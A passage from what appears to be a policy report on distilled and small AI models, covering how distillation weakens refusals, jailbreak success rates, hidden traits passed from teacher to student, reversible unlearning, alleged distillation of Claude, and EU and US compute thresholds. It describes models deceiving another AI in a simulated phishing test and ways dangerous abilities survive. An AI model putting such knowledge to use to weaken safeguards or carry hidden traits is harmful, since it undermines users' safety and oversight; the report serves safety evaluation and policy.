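In English, the student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests. The difference on cyberattacks could be chance, since that test has only 377 prompts, but the 27-point drop on harmful code could not. The student was also less safe than R1 on two of the tests, so a developer who assumed it would be at least as safe as the worse of those two models would have been wrong.

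The Chinese results are more favourable. The student became worse at recognizing risky content in multiple-choice questions, but it refused more of the risky questions and gave half as many harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had been trained on little Chinese text and that the new examples improved its understanding. That could explain why training that made the model less safe in another language made it safer in Chinese.

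On all seven tests, the student's score moved from its starting model's score towards that of its teacher, R1, but by widely varying amounts. On refusing risky Chinese questions, the student's score covered about a sixth of the gap, while on harmful code it moved past R1's. The teacher's results therefore gave some indication of which way the student's scores would move, but not much of how far.

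The student's unsafe answers could also do more damage than Llama's. Zhou and colleagues had the models try to deceive another AI model in a simulated phishing attack and graded their skill from 0 to 5. Llama scored 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89. So distillation from R1 made the student more capable than Llama as well as somewhat less cautious.

For all six students, Zhang and colleagues reported these averages on the Chinese tests:

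| Measure | Chat versions of the starting models | Students | Students after extra safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognized | 76.17% | 74.00% | 83.12% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.65% | 59.36% | 66.92% |
| Responsible guidance given | 55.58% | 50.65% | 65.88% |
| Harmful answers (lower is better) | 5.58% | 3.13% | 1.55% |

The first two columns show results before and after distillation only for the 70B student, although Zhang and colleagues describe them that way for all six. They compared the other five students with finished chat models, but according to DeepSeek's paper, those students were made from the unfinished base versions. Those five comparisons are still useful because they show how the students differ from the chat models a customer might otherwise have used, but they don't isolate the effect of distillation.

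The averages also hide large differences between the students. Although all six belong to one family and were trained on the same examples, one student's results would have been a poor substitute for another's. The 14B student recognized 9.8 points less of the risky content than its corresponding chat model, while the 8B student recognized 7.3 points more than its own. The 14B and 32B chat models gave no harmful answers, but their distilled counterparts gave a few. All six students were worse than their chat models at recognizing discrimination, with the 7B student scoring 36.1% compared with 61.5% for its chat model.

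### Why refusals weaken

Zhou and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning itself had damaged Llama's safety training, and later work supports this. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks alone can make a student more useful but weaken its existing refusals of harmful requests. The experiments covered only general instructions and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers expect the same problem when a developer retrains the whole model, though perhaps to a different degree.

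Distillation can make a student less safe even when the teacher is safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to use distillation to help models resist jailbreaks in several languages. Only 3.1% of the jailbreaks worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, but the students became less safe. The researchers suggest that the students magnified the teacher's few mistakes, or that they copied surface features of its answers without learning what makes a request harmful. The students may also have forgotten some of their earlier safety training.

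*DART* (2026) offers a similar explanation from a different task, in which models had to judge when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers hypothesize that distillation passes on knowledge spelled out in the training examples but loses constraints the examples leave unstated. This fits the DeepSeek students, whose examples were full of worked mathematics, but the researchers say the hypothesis needs more study.

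Distilled models can do worse on some safety measures and better on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, toxic answers rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%, but stereotyped answers more than doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. The distilled models were better at protecting private information, leaking it 49.7% of the time in one test that tries to extract it, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. A developer who tested only for toxicity or only for privacy would have missed the increase in stereotyped answers.

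### Restoring refusals with more training

Developers can repair much of the damage with further training. Zhang and colleagues trained the students on about 50,000 new examples, a mix of safety instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The students then did better on all four Chinese measures than they had before, and better than the chat models. Their abilities declined only slightly overall. Scores on a mathematics benchmark fell by at most 3.1 points, coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, and one student gained 5 points in science. The new examples covered subjects that the Chinese benchmark also tests, such as discrimination, so the improvement may be smaller for other dangers.

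The result depends heavily on the method. *SafeChain* (2025) introduced a set of safety examples for reasoning models and found that it worked better than existing sets on DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several methods on the 7B student. The student trained with SafeChain still complied with 45.2% of the attacks in StrongReject, the jailbreak benchmark OpenAI used for o3-mini, and 48.0% of those in WildJailbreak, another benchmark.

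The researchers' own method, which teaches the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning, reduced these rates to 5.4% and 18.8%. Researchers usually have more practice with their own method than with others, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. One test isn't enough to judge a method. Another method, R2D, reduced successful attacks to 16.3% on StrongReject, but 65.0% still succeeded on WildJailbreak.

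A developer therefore can't assume that a student has inherited refusals from its teacher or its starting model. It also can't assume that later safety training has restored them, since two training methods can leave the same student with very different weaknesses. The developer has to test the version it will release, and most of these tests are automated and fairly cheap.

### Hidden traits

A student can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in its training examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their design. The researchers tell the teacher to adopt a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They train the student on those numbers. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal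 and may include cat puns in its answers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A plausible explanation is that two models with the same starting weights store a trait similarly, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also moves it towards the other's preferences. If the starting weights differed, the same training would have no particular tendency to pass on the trait.

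*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA and disputes how general it is. If that is right, a developer that retrains all of a student's weights has less reason to worry. But the researchers used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is harder to tell whether their explanation covers the GPT results.

Hidden traits are unlikely to have passed from R1 to its students, because R1 was built on DeepSeek's own base model and the students were built on Qwen and Llama. The risk is greater when a company prunes its own flagship to make a small variant, because the two models share many weights. If the flagship had an undiscovered fault, removing every visible sign of it from the training examples might not keep it out of the smaller model.

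A fault such as weakened refusals may not spread from teacher to student as easily as a harmless fondness for cats. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) proposes to measure this spread by weakening a teacher's refusals by a controlled amount. It also notes that evaluations of distilled models usually check whether the student kept the teacher's skills, but not whether its safety behaviour changed.

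For now, a developer can't assume that hidden traits do or don't carry over from teacher to student. There is good reason to look for them if the two models share a base model, but they are unlikely to carry over if their base models differ. In either case, testers can use the known faults in the teacher's report to decide what to look for in the student.

### Leaving unwanted abilities behind

Distillation can also make a student safer than its teacher. Unlearning is training meant to remove a dangerous ability from a model, but it usually hides the ability without erasing it, and a few steps of further training can bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new student, starting from random weights, to imitate a model that had been through unlearning. The student learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted ability.

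This works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the hidden ability. The student's starting weights matter just as much. Lee and colleagues found that when a model already had a dangerous ability, training it on perfect examples from a model that had never seen the dangerous information did not reliably remove that ability. A student built from an existing model can therefore keep a dangerous ability that its teacher never had.

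Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried a method that needs less. They partly scrambled the weights of a copy of the model, then distilled the original, after unlearning, into that copy. This made the unlearning harder to reverse on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

DeepSeek did nothing like this with R1, and its students started from intact models. Ordinary refusal training isn't a substitute for unlearning, because a teacher that refuses questions about weapons may still pass on the general science, coding and planning skills that an attacker would need. A developer could fairly claim that its small variant lacks an ability the flagship has only if it had tried to restore the ability with further training and failed.

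### Students made without the teacher's developer's consent

Sometimes the company that trains the student has no access to the teacher's unpublished test results and no permission to use its outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers in violation of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and most of the exchanges targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

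These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, and the company also used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the allegations in *Fortune*, placed them in a long-running debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

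Anthropic argued that models made this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but it published no tests of those models. The experiments on DeepSeek's students make the claim plausible. Training on examples of coding and reasoning passes on those skills much better than refusals, and distillation can't copy the filters and account monitoring that a company runs around its model. Anthropic's warning that dangerous abilities could spread with many protections "stripped out entirely" is harder to assess. The 70B student of R1 still responded safely to almost half of the policy-breaking requests in Zhou and colleagues' English test, and a company that makes a student can add its own safety training.

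Claude's system cards can't replace a safety report on such a student, because Anthropic tested Claude's weights with Claude's safeguards in place, and the student has neither. The student's developer could also hardly cite the cards without admitting where its training data came from. The cards might give outsiders a rough idea of which dangerous skills to test for, but the developer would still have to do its own testing.

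A developer may not know all of its model's teachers. DeepSeek says that the web pages it used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it did not collect them deliberately. It acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. A developer needs to know a model's teachers to reuse their safety assessments, but not to test the finished model itself.

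## What European and American law requires for small and distilled models

The European Union, California and New York all require developers to document the dangers of their most advanced AI models, and they identify those models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A small model trained from random weights on a flagship model's answers can therefore fall outside rules that cover a pruned copy of the same flagship, even if the small model and the pruned copy are equally capable.

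### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose AI models and a heavier set for those "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models belong in each group. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

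A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Its developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, but these duties do not include publishing a safety report.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

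For most large language models, developers can estimate the number of operations, C, as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10²³. On the same amount of text, a model would need about 93 billion parameters to reach 10²⁵. The largest of DeepSeek's distilled students has 70 billion.

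The Act also puts a general-purpose model in the upper group if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", however much compute its training used. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A cheap model that matches the most advanced ones could therefore fall under the heavier duties even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But for now only the compute rules require a developer to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to find such a model itself unless the developer volunteered the information.

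The presumption can also apply to a model that is large but weak. The developer can then contest it with benchmark results and details of the model's design, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and the heavier duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't rebut the presumption by citing safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still poses systemic risk even with good safeguards.

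### Counting the operations behind a student

The Commission's general rule is to count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. It makes several exceptions, including one that is very important for distillation.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes |
| Training the weights the student starts from | Yes |
| Running the teacher to write private training examples | Yes, including examples the developer throws away |
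| Running the teacher to write publicly accessible examples | No |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Safety tests and red-teaming | No |

A developer that uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a flagship model doesn't count them toward the total for a student model with its own weights. It does have to count the operations the flagship used to generate the student's training data.

That work can exceed the student's own training. Of the six operations per parameter and token in the formula, about two are for running the model and four for adjusting it. Suppose the student has P parameters, the teacher has T, and the developer trains the student once on D tokens after keeping a share k of everything the teacher wrote. The total is roughly

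6 · P · D + 2 · T · D / k

If the student's training took 10²⁴ operations, the teacher is ten times its size, and the developer keeps every example the teacher generates, the total is 4.3 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. If the developer keeps only one example in ten, as in an illustration the Commission uses, the total rises to 3.4 × 10²⁵, more than three times the threshold. Developers normally filter carefully, as DeepSeek did for its students.

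The exception for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish a teacher's outputs before training a student on them, because the same student could then fall below the threshold. The Commission made the exception because synthetic text on the open web may be impossible to tell apart from other text.

A company that distils a competitor's model through a paid service would have to guess how much compute the teacher used to generate the outputs. The outputs are private, so that compute appears to count, but the company doesn't know how large the teacher is. The Commission asks for estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement.

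Lawyers have read these rules differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets them as counting the original model's computation toward both distilled and quantized variants. This is clearly right for a quantized model, but for a distilled student it conflicts with the Commission's explicit exception for the training of parent models, unless the Commission treats student and teacher as the same model.

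### Whether the student is a separate model

The European Commission defines "model" broadly because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under this definition, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same developer later builds from that run counts as the same model.

A pruned or quantized flagship clearly fits this description. A student trained from random weights fits it poorly because it has had its own foundational training run. The exception for parent models would also have little purpose if every student counted as part of its teacher. But the guidelines don't settle this, and a developer that relies on the narrower reading takes some legal risk.

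A developer has to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, so the assessment must include any small variant that counts as part of the flagship. For companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, the definition of a model covers its most advanced versions and those that "are used widely". A mini model that serves all of a chatbot's free users would surely count.

The rules are looser for a business that modifies another company's model. It normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects this to happen "only in exceptional circumstances". A company that used 10²⁴ operations to distill new skills into an open model would pass the threshold only if the open model had taken less than 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The original model here is the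 one whose weights the company changes, not the teacher model whose answers it uses.

### The Code of Practice's test for related models

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the part on severe dangers, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before selling a model with systemic risk, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

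The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". There are three conditions:

1. The developer put it on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent in the Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted with a company's own models. For anyone else's model, the company needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.
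3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the danger could arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks. These must cover both general ability and the specific danger. The developer may disregard a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
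3. There is no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to suspect an increase.

The developer applies the test separately to each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A small variant could therefore pass the test for weapons risk but fail it for cyberattacks. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

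Passing brings three exemptions, all of which concern outside scrutiny:

- The developer doesn't need independent evaluators to assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a developer is also excused if it can't find any after reasonable efforts.
- It doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, which would otherwise include the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning.
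- It doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Other developers have to publish them only when that is needed to reduce risks.

The AI Office still receives a Model Report, and one report can cover several models if a reader couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others. A good deal of what regulators learn about a small variant may therefore never reach its users.

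This test is stricter than the argument in Google's early Flash cards that Flash was less capable than Pro overall. The Code also requires scores on tests of the danger itself, and none may be higher than the reference model's. Haiku 4.5 would have had trouble meeting this requirement in biology if Anthropic had used Sonnet 4 as the reference, because it scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one of the long virology tasks.

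The condition on safeguards is just as demanding when the reference model is dangerous. Regulators may accept a flagship that could help an attacker because its developer has protected it with filters and monitoring. If the cheaper version has weaker safeguards, the developer can't rely on the flagship's result without showing that the cheaper version's capabilities are low enough to compensate.

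The test has two weaknesses, however. A model can serve as a reference because it was on sale before July 2025, even if its developer never published a safety assessment. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card, is old enough to qualify. The test also relies on lightweight benchmarks, and a quick set of questions might have missed thinking-mini's lead over the larger GPT-5 thinking model in simulated network attacks.

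The Code guards against the risk that nobody revisits inherited assessments. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its flagship therefore can't keep citing the flagship's old results for the cheaper models.

The Code also exempts signatories from its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. Many small variants probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

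### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act set their training compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Europe's. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the current text of RAISE, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" that threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that New York adopted California's definition of covered models.

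The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A pruned flagship's count therefore includes the flagship's operations, while a student with new weights starts from zero. The computation a teacher model uses to write training data counts in Europe but probably not in New York, because the New York text doesn't mention it.

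A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, a website, and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card or model card.

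Whether a small version of a frontier model needs its own report depends on what "substantially modified" means. The law largely lets the developer decide. A large developer must explain in advance, in its published safety framework, how it makes that decision, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. But one company could still treat a quantized flagship model as a new version while another treats it as the same product.

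These reports also cover much less than a typical system card. New York law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons, a model committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A developer could satisfy the law without publishing any results on hate speech or ordinary jailbreaks, although small models have often differed most from their flagships on those tests.

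### New York's clause on distilled models

New York came close to regulating distilled models directly. The RAISE bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the distillation clause in the version the governor signed that December applied if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The clause defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

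Senate Bill 8828 repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that has neither a distillation clause nor a minimum cost, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor negotiated the changes with lawmakers and signed them on 27 March 2026.

The recorded objections were to the whole bill. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged the governor in June 2025 to veto it, according to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. In the findings at the start of the 2026 bill, lawmakers praised transparency but did not mention distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as bringing the two states' laws closer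 together, which may make compliance easier for companies that operate in both. New York most likely lost the clause because lawmakers copied California's definition, not because they had concluded that distilled models were safe.

There was a good case for the clause, because DeepSeek's student models show that a developer can transfer much of a large model's skill with a small fraction of the computation, and a simple count of operations doesn't reflect this. The drafting was weaker, because a developer can't tell before training whether a student will end up with "similar or equivalent capabilities" and may not know every model the student learns from.

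The clause would also have missed the most worrying case, a newcomer that copied a competitor's flagship model for $8 million. RAISE applied only to large developers, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

### One student under four laws

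Suppose a company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a student model on the outputs of its own teacher model, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The project costs $8 million in compute. The student starts from random weights and generates text. The company earns more than $500 million a year, keeps the training examples private, and charges for access to the student.

The European answer depends on how much computation the teacher used, which can be roughly estimated from the $8 million budget. In one of the Commission's examples, 6.5 × 10²³ operations took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, the student's own training would take about 570,000 hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost $1.7 million, leaving most of the budget for running the teacher. The whole budget would buy about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. Real costs vary a great deal, but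 the student would probably stay below the threshold.

| Law | Status of the student | What the company owes for the student |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, probably without systemic risk | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| California, SB 53 | Not a frontier model | No transparency report |
| New York, RAISE as amended | Not a frontier model | No transparency report |
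| Illinois, SB 315, assuming California's definition | Not a frontier model | No transparency report |

The Illinois result rests entirely on that assumption. A clause like New York's old one would reverse it.

Even under that old clause, the answer would have depended on whether the part of the $8 million spent on running the teacher counted as compute cost. An early print of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, defined compute cost as the price of the computation used in training, at average American cloud rates. If that definition excluded running the teacher, the student's compute cost would be $1.7 million, well below the $5 million minimum. If it included running the teacher, the company would have needed the state's required safety protocol for the student.

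The teacher, by contrast, is far above every threshold, so the company must give the AI Office a risk assessment and, if it has signed the Code, a Model Report. In California and New York, it must publish a safety framework and a transparency report with summaries of catastrophic risk. The New York text does not require the teacher's report to mention the student.

Suppose the company had instead pruned the teacher and retrained what was left, again with 10²⁴ operations. The total would then be 3.01 × 10²⁶, and the small model would fall under the heavier rules everywhere in the table. In Europe, the company would have to include it in its continuing assessment as a version of the flagship. In the two American states, it would need its own transparency report if it was a new or substantially modified model. A company can therefore have completely different legal duties for two small models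 with the same abilities and price, and customers cannot tell which kind they are using.

If an outsider had made the original student from the teacher's answers, it would have to produce the same ordinary European documents but no American report. If the student turned out to pose systemic risk, the outsider couldn't use the teacher as a safe reference model, because it has no access to the teacher's weights.

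### Enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied in Europe since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies that follow the Code of Practice, it intends to focus on checking that they comply with it.

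Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline covers a model throughout its life, and the definition of a model is broad, so a small variant released in 2026 might also get the later deadline if it belongs to a flagship from early 2025. However, a developer making that argument would also be conceding that the variant shares the flagship's risk classification.

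New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and large developers will send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally. Running a flagship model to produce training data for a student model presumably counts as internal use, so the office could learn about risks at that stage even when the student is exempt.

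### Whether compute is the right measure

The main objection to these thresholds is that they miss small models with dangerous abilities. A distilled student can get much of its skill from its teacher, as DeepSeek's did, but the student's compute count excludes the teacher's own training. As capability density rises, a fixed threshold will miss more such models. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

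Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a developer must be able to tell in advance whether the law applies. It has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take, but it can't know how good the model will be at hacking until the model exists. The AI Act relies on this early estimate of compute when it requires developers to give notice before training ends. The Commission also wanted a condition that many companies could check easily.

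This argument is persuasive for duties that begin during training, such as notifying a regulator or protecting the weights. It is much less so for a report due on release day, when the developer has a finished model and can run automated tests on it, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5. A law could use compute to decide which developers must give early warning, and measured capability to decide which must report at release.

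European law partly does this, since a model can qualify through its abilities and the Commission can designate one trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the formal criteria, which would make that route more useful for small variants. The American definition has no alternative to the count of operations.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch every capable distilled model would also cover many harmless models. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* noted that the 10²⁵ threshold captured every frontier model of the time. But the experts who led the drafting of the Code had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the heavier duties, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it, to let developers contest the presumption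 quickly, and to explore thresholds based on capability.

From January 2028, New York's new office must report to the governor and legislature every year and can recommend changes to the law, which could include bringing back a clause on distillation.

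## Size, capability, price and reach as grounds for a report

The main measures legislators could use to replace or supplement the compute thresholds are a model's size, its measured capability, its price and the number of people who use it. A developer learns these at different times, which limits how a rule can use them.

| Criterion | What it tracks | When the developer knows it | Who uses it |
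|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or training compute | The resources behind the model | Before training | The EU, California and New York, which set thresholds for compute |
| Measured capability | What the model can do in tests | After training | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in their safety frameworks; the EU as a second route into its heavier duties |
| Price | How many attempts a user can afford | At release | Google, as one factor in its estimates of cyber risk |
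| Number of users | How many people an ordinary failure can reach | Roughly at release, precisely only later | The EU, as one ground for designating a model |

### Capability density

A limit on size ages badly because developers keep fitting more ability into the same number of parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this with capability density:

ρ = R(S) / N

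Here N is the model's number of parameters, S is its score on a set of benchmarks, and R(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Xiao and colleagues estimated R(S) in two steps. They trained reference models of six sizes, the largest with about 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve from size to loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answers a low probability. Models this small do little better than guessing on the benchmarks, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve from loss to score. To find the reference size for a score, they read the curves backwards, from score to loss and then from loss to size.

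The researchers applied the method to 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the later Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B reached about 3. The highest density of any model doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The journal version of the paper covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

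At that rate, a capability that needs 100 billion parameters today would need this many billion a year later:

100 / 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 9.3

A law that covered models above 100 billion parameters would have to lower its threshold to about 9 billion after a year to keep covering models with the same capability.

Compute thresholds become outdated more slowly, but they have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach a given capability. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take fewer than 10²⁵ about 15 months from now. A new model below Europe's threshold could then be as capable as one at California's threshold today.

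### What the density trend leaves out

The doubling time describes the best open model at each date, so a typical small model will be less dense. Xiao and colleagues also excluded models with later instruction training and gave no credit for long reasoning, although most of the small variants in this debate have both. They extrapolated the reference sizes for large models, because their largest reference model had fewer than a billion parameters. Their team also develops the MiniCPM models, which do well on this measure.

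Some of the apparent growth may come from contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work.

Shrinking an existing model usually doesn't raise its density. Of the pruned and distilled models that Xiao and colleagues compared with their originals, only Gemma 2 9B was denser, possibly because developers had trained the others too little. The trend is therefore a reason to expect a new small model to catch up with an older flagship, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did with 3.1 Pro on Google's published benchmarks, but not to expect a pruned or distilled variant to match the flagship it came from.

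Factual knowledge doesn't seem to follow the density trend. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a little-known institution opened. If the trend applied to these facts, the share of questions that models of a given size answer correctly would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, the gain was about 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

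Li's explanation is that a model can learn to reason more efficiently, but has to store each arbitrary fact in its weights. Earlier research estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A small variant may therefore match a flagship at coding but know much less specialist biology, just as GPT-5's thinking-nano knew far fewer general facts than the flagship. Web search narrows this gap when the missing facts are online, so a developer that relies on the gap as a safety margin should test the small model with search switched on.

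Outsiders would also struggle to enforce a limit on parameters. Li used the same questions to estimate the size of closed models, but the 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so a model estimated at 30 billion parameters could have anywhere from about 10 billion to 90 billion. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Flash 284 billion parameters in total but only 13 billion active, so a law would have to specify which number counts.

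Li's questions may be more useful for checking whether two models are related. Two models that give the same wrong answers about obscure facts probably share weights or training. Without access to the weights, Li's test can distinguish models that share them from models trained independently. Outsiders could use it to check a developer's claim that a small variant is close enough to its flagship to share test results.

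### Measured capability

Capability is the criterion most closely tied to danger. It would cover a capable small model trained cheaply on a flagship model's answers, but not a large, weak one. OpenAI favours this criterion for national rules in the United States, and the experts who led the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice asked the European Commission to explore it.

It is difficult to decide which capability to measure. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A rule that used the general index would therefore overstate how close open models are to closed ones in cybersecurity. A general measure can also understate a specific capability, as shown by o3-mini's higher autonomy rating than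 o1.

A capability rule also requires a developer to test every model first, but the developer could automate those tests and use the results to decide whether experts need to examine the model further.

A capability score also depends on how much the tester spends, because more attempts, more reasoning and better tools can all raise it. A cheaper model may therefore score below the flagship when each gets one attempt, but match or beat it when the tester spends the same amount on each.

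### How fast capability gets cheaper

Estimates of how quickly prices fall vary widely because researchers measure different things. Epoch AI measured the price per token of models that reached fixed scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, and the rate across all the scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest declines were recent at the time of publication, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

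*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead used the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Benchmark cost is closer than price per token to what a user pays, because a model with cheap tokens can use many of them.

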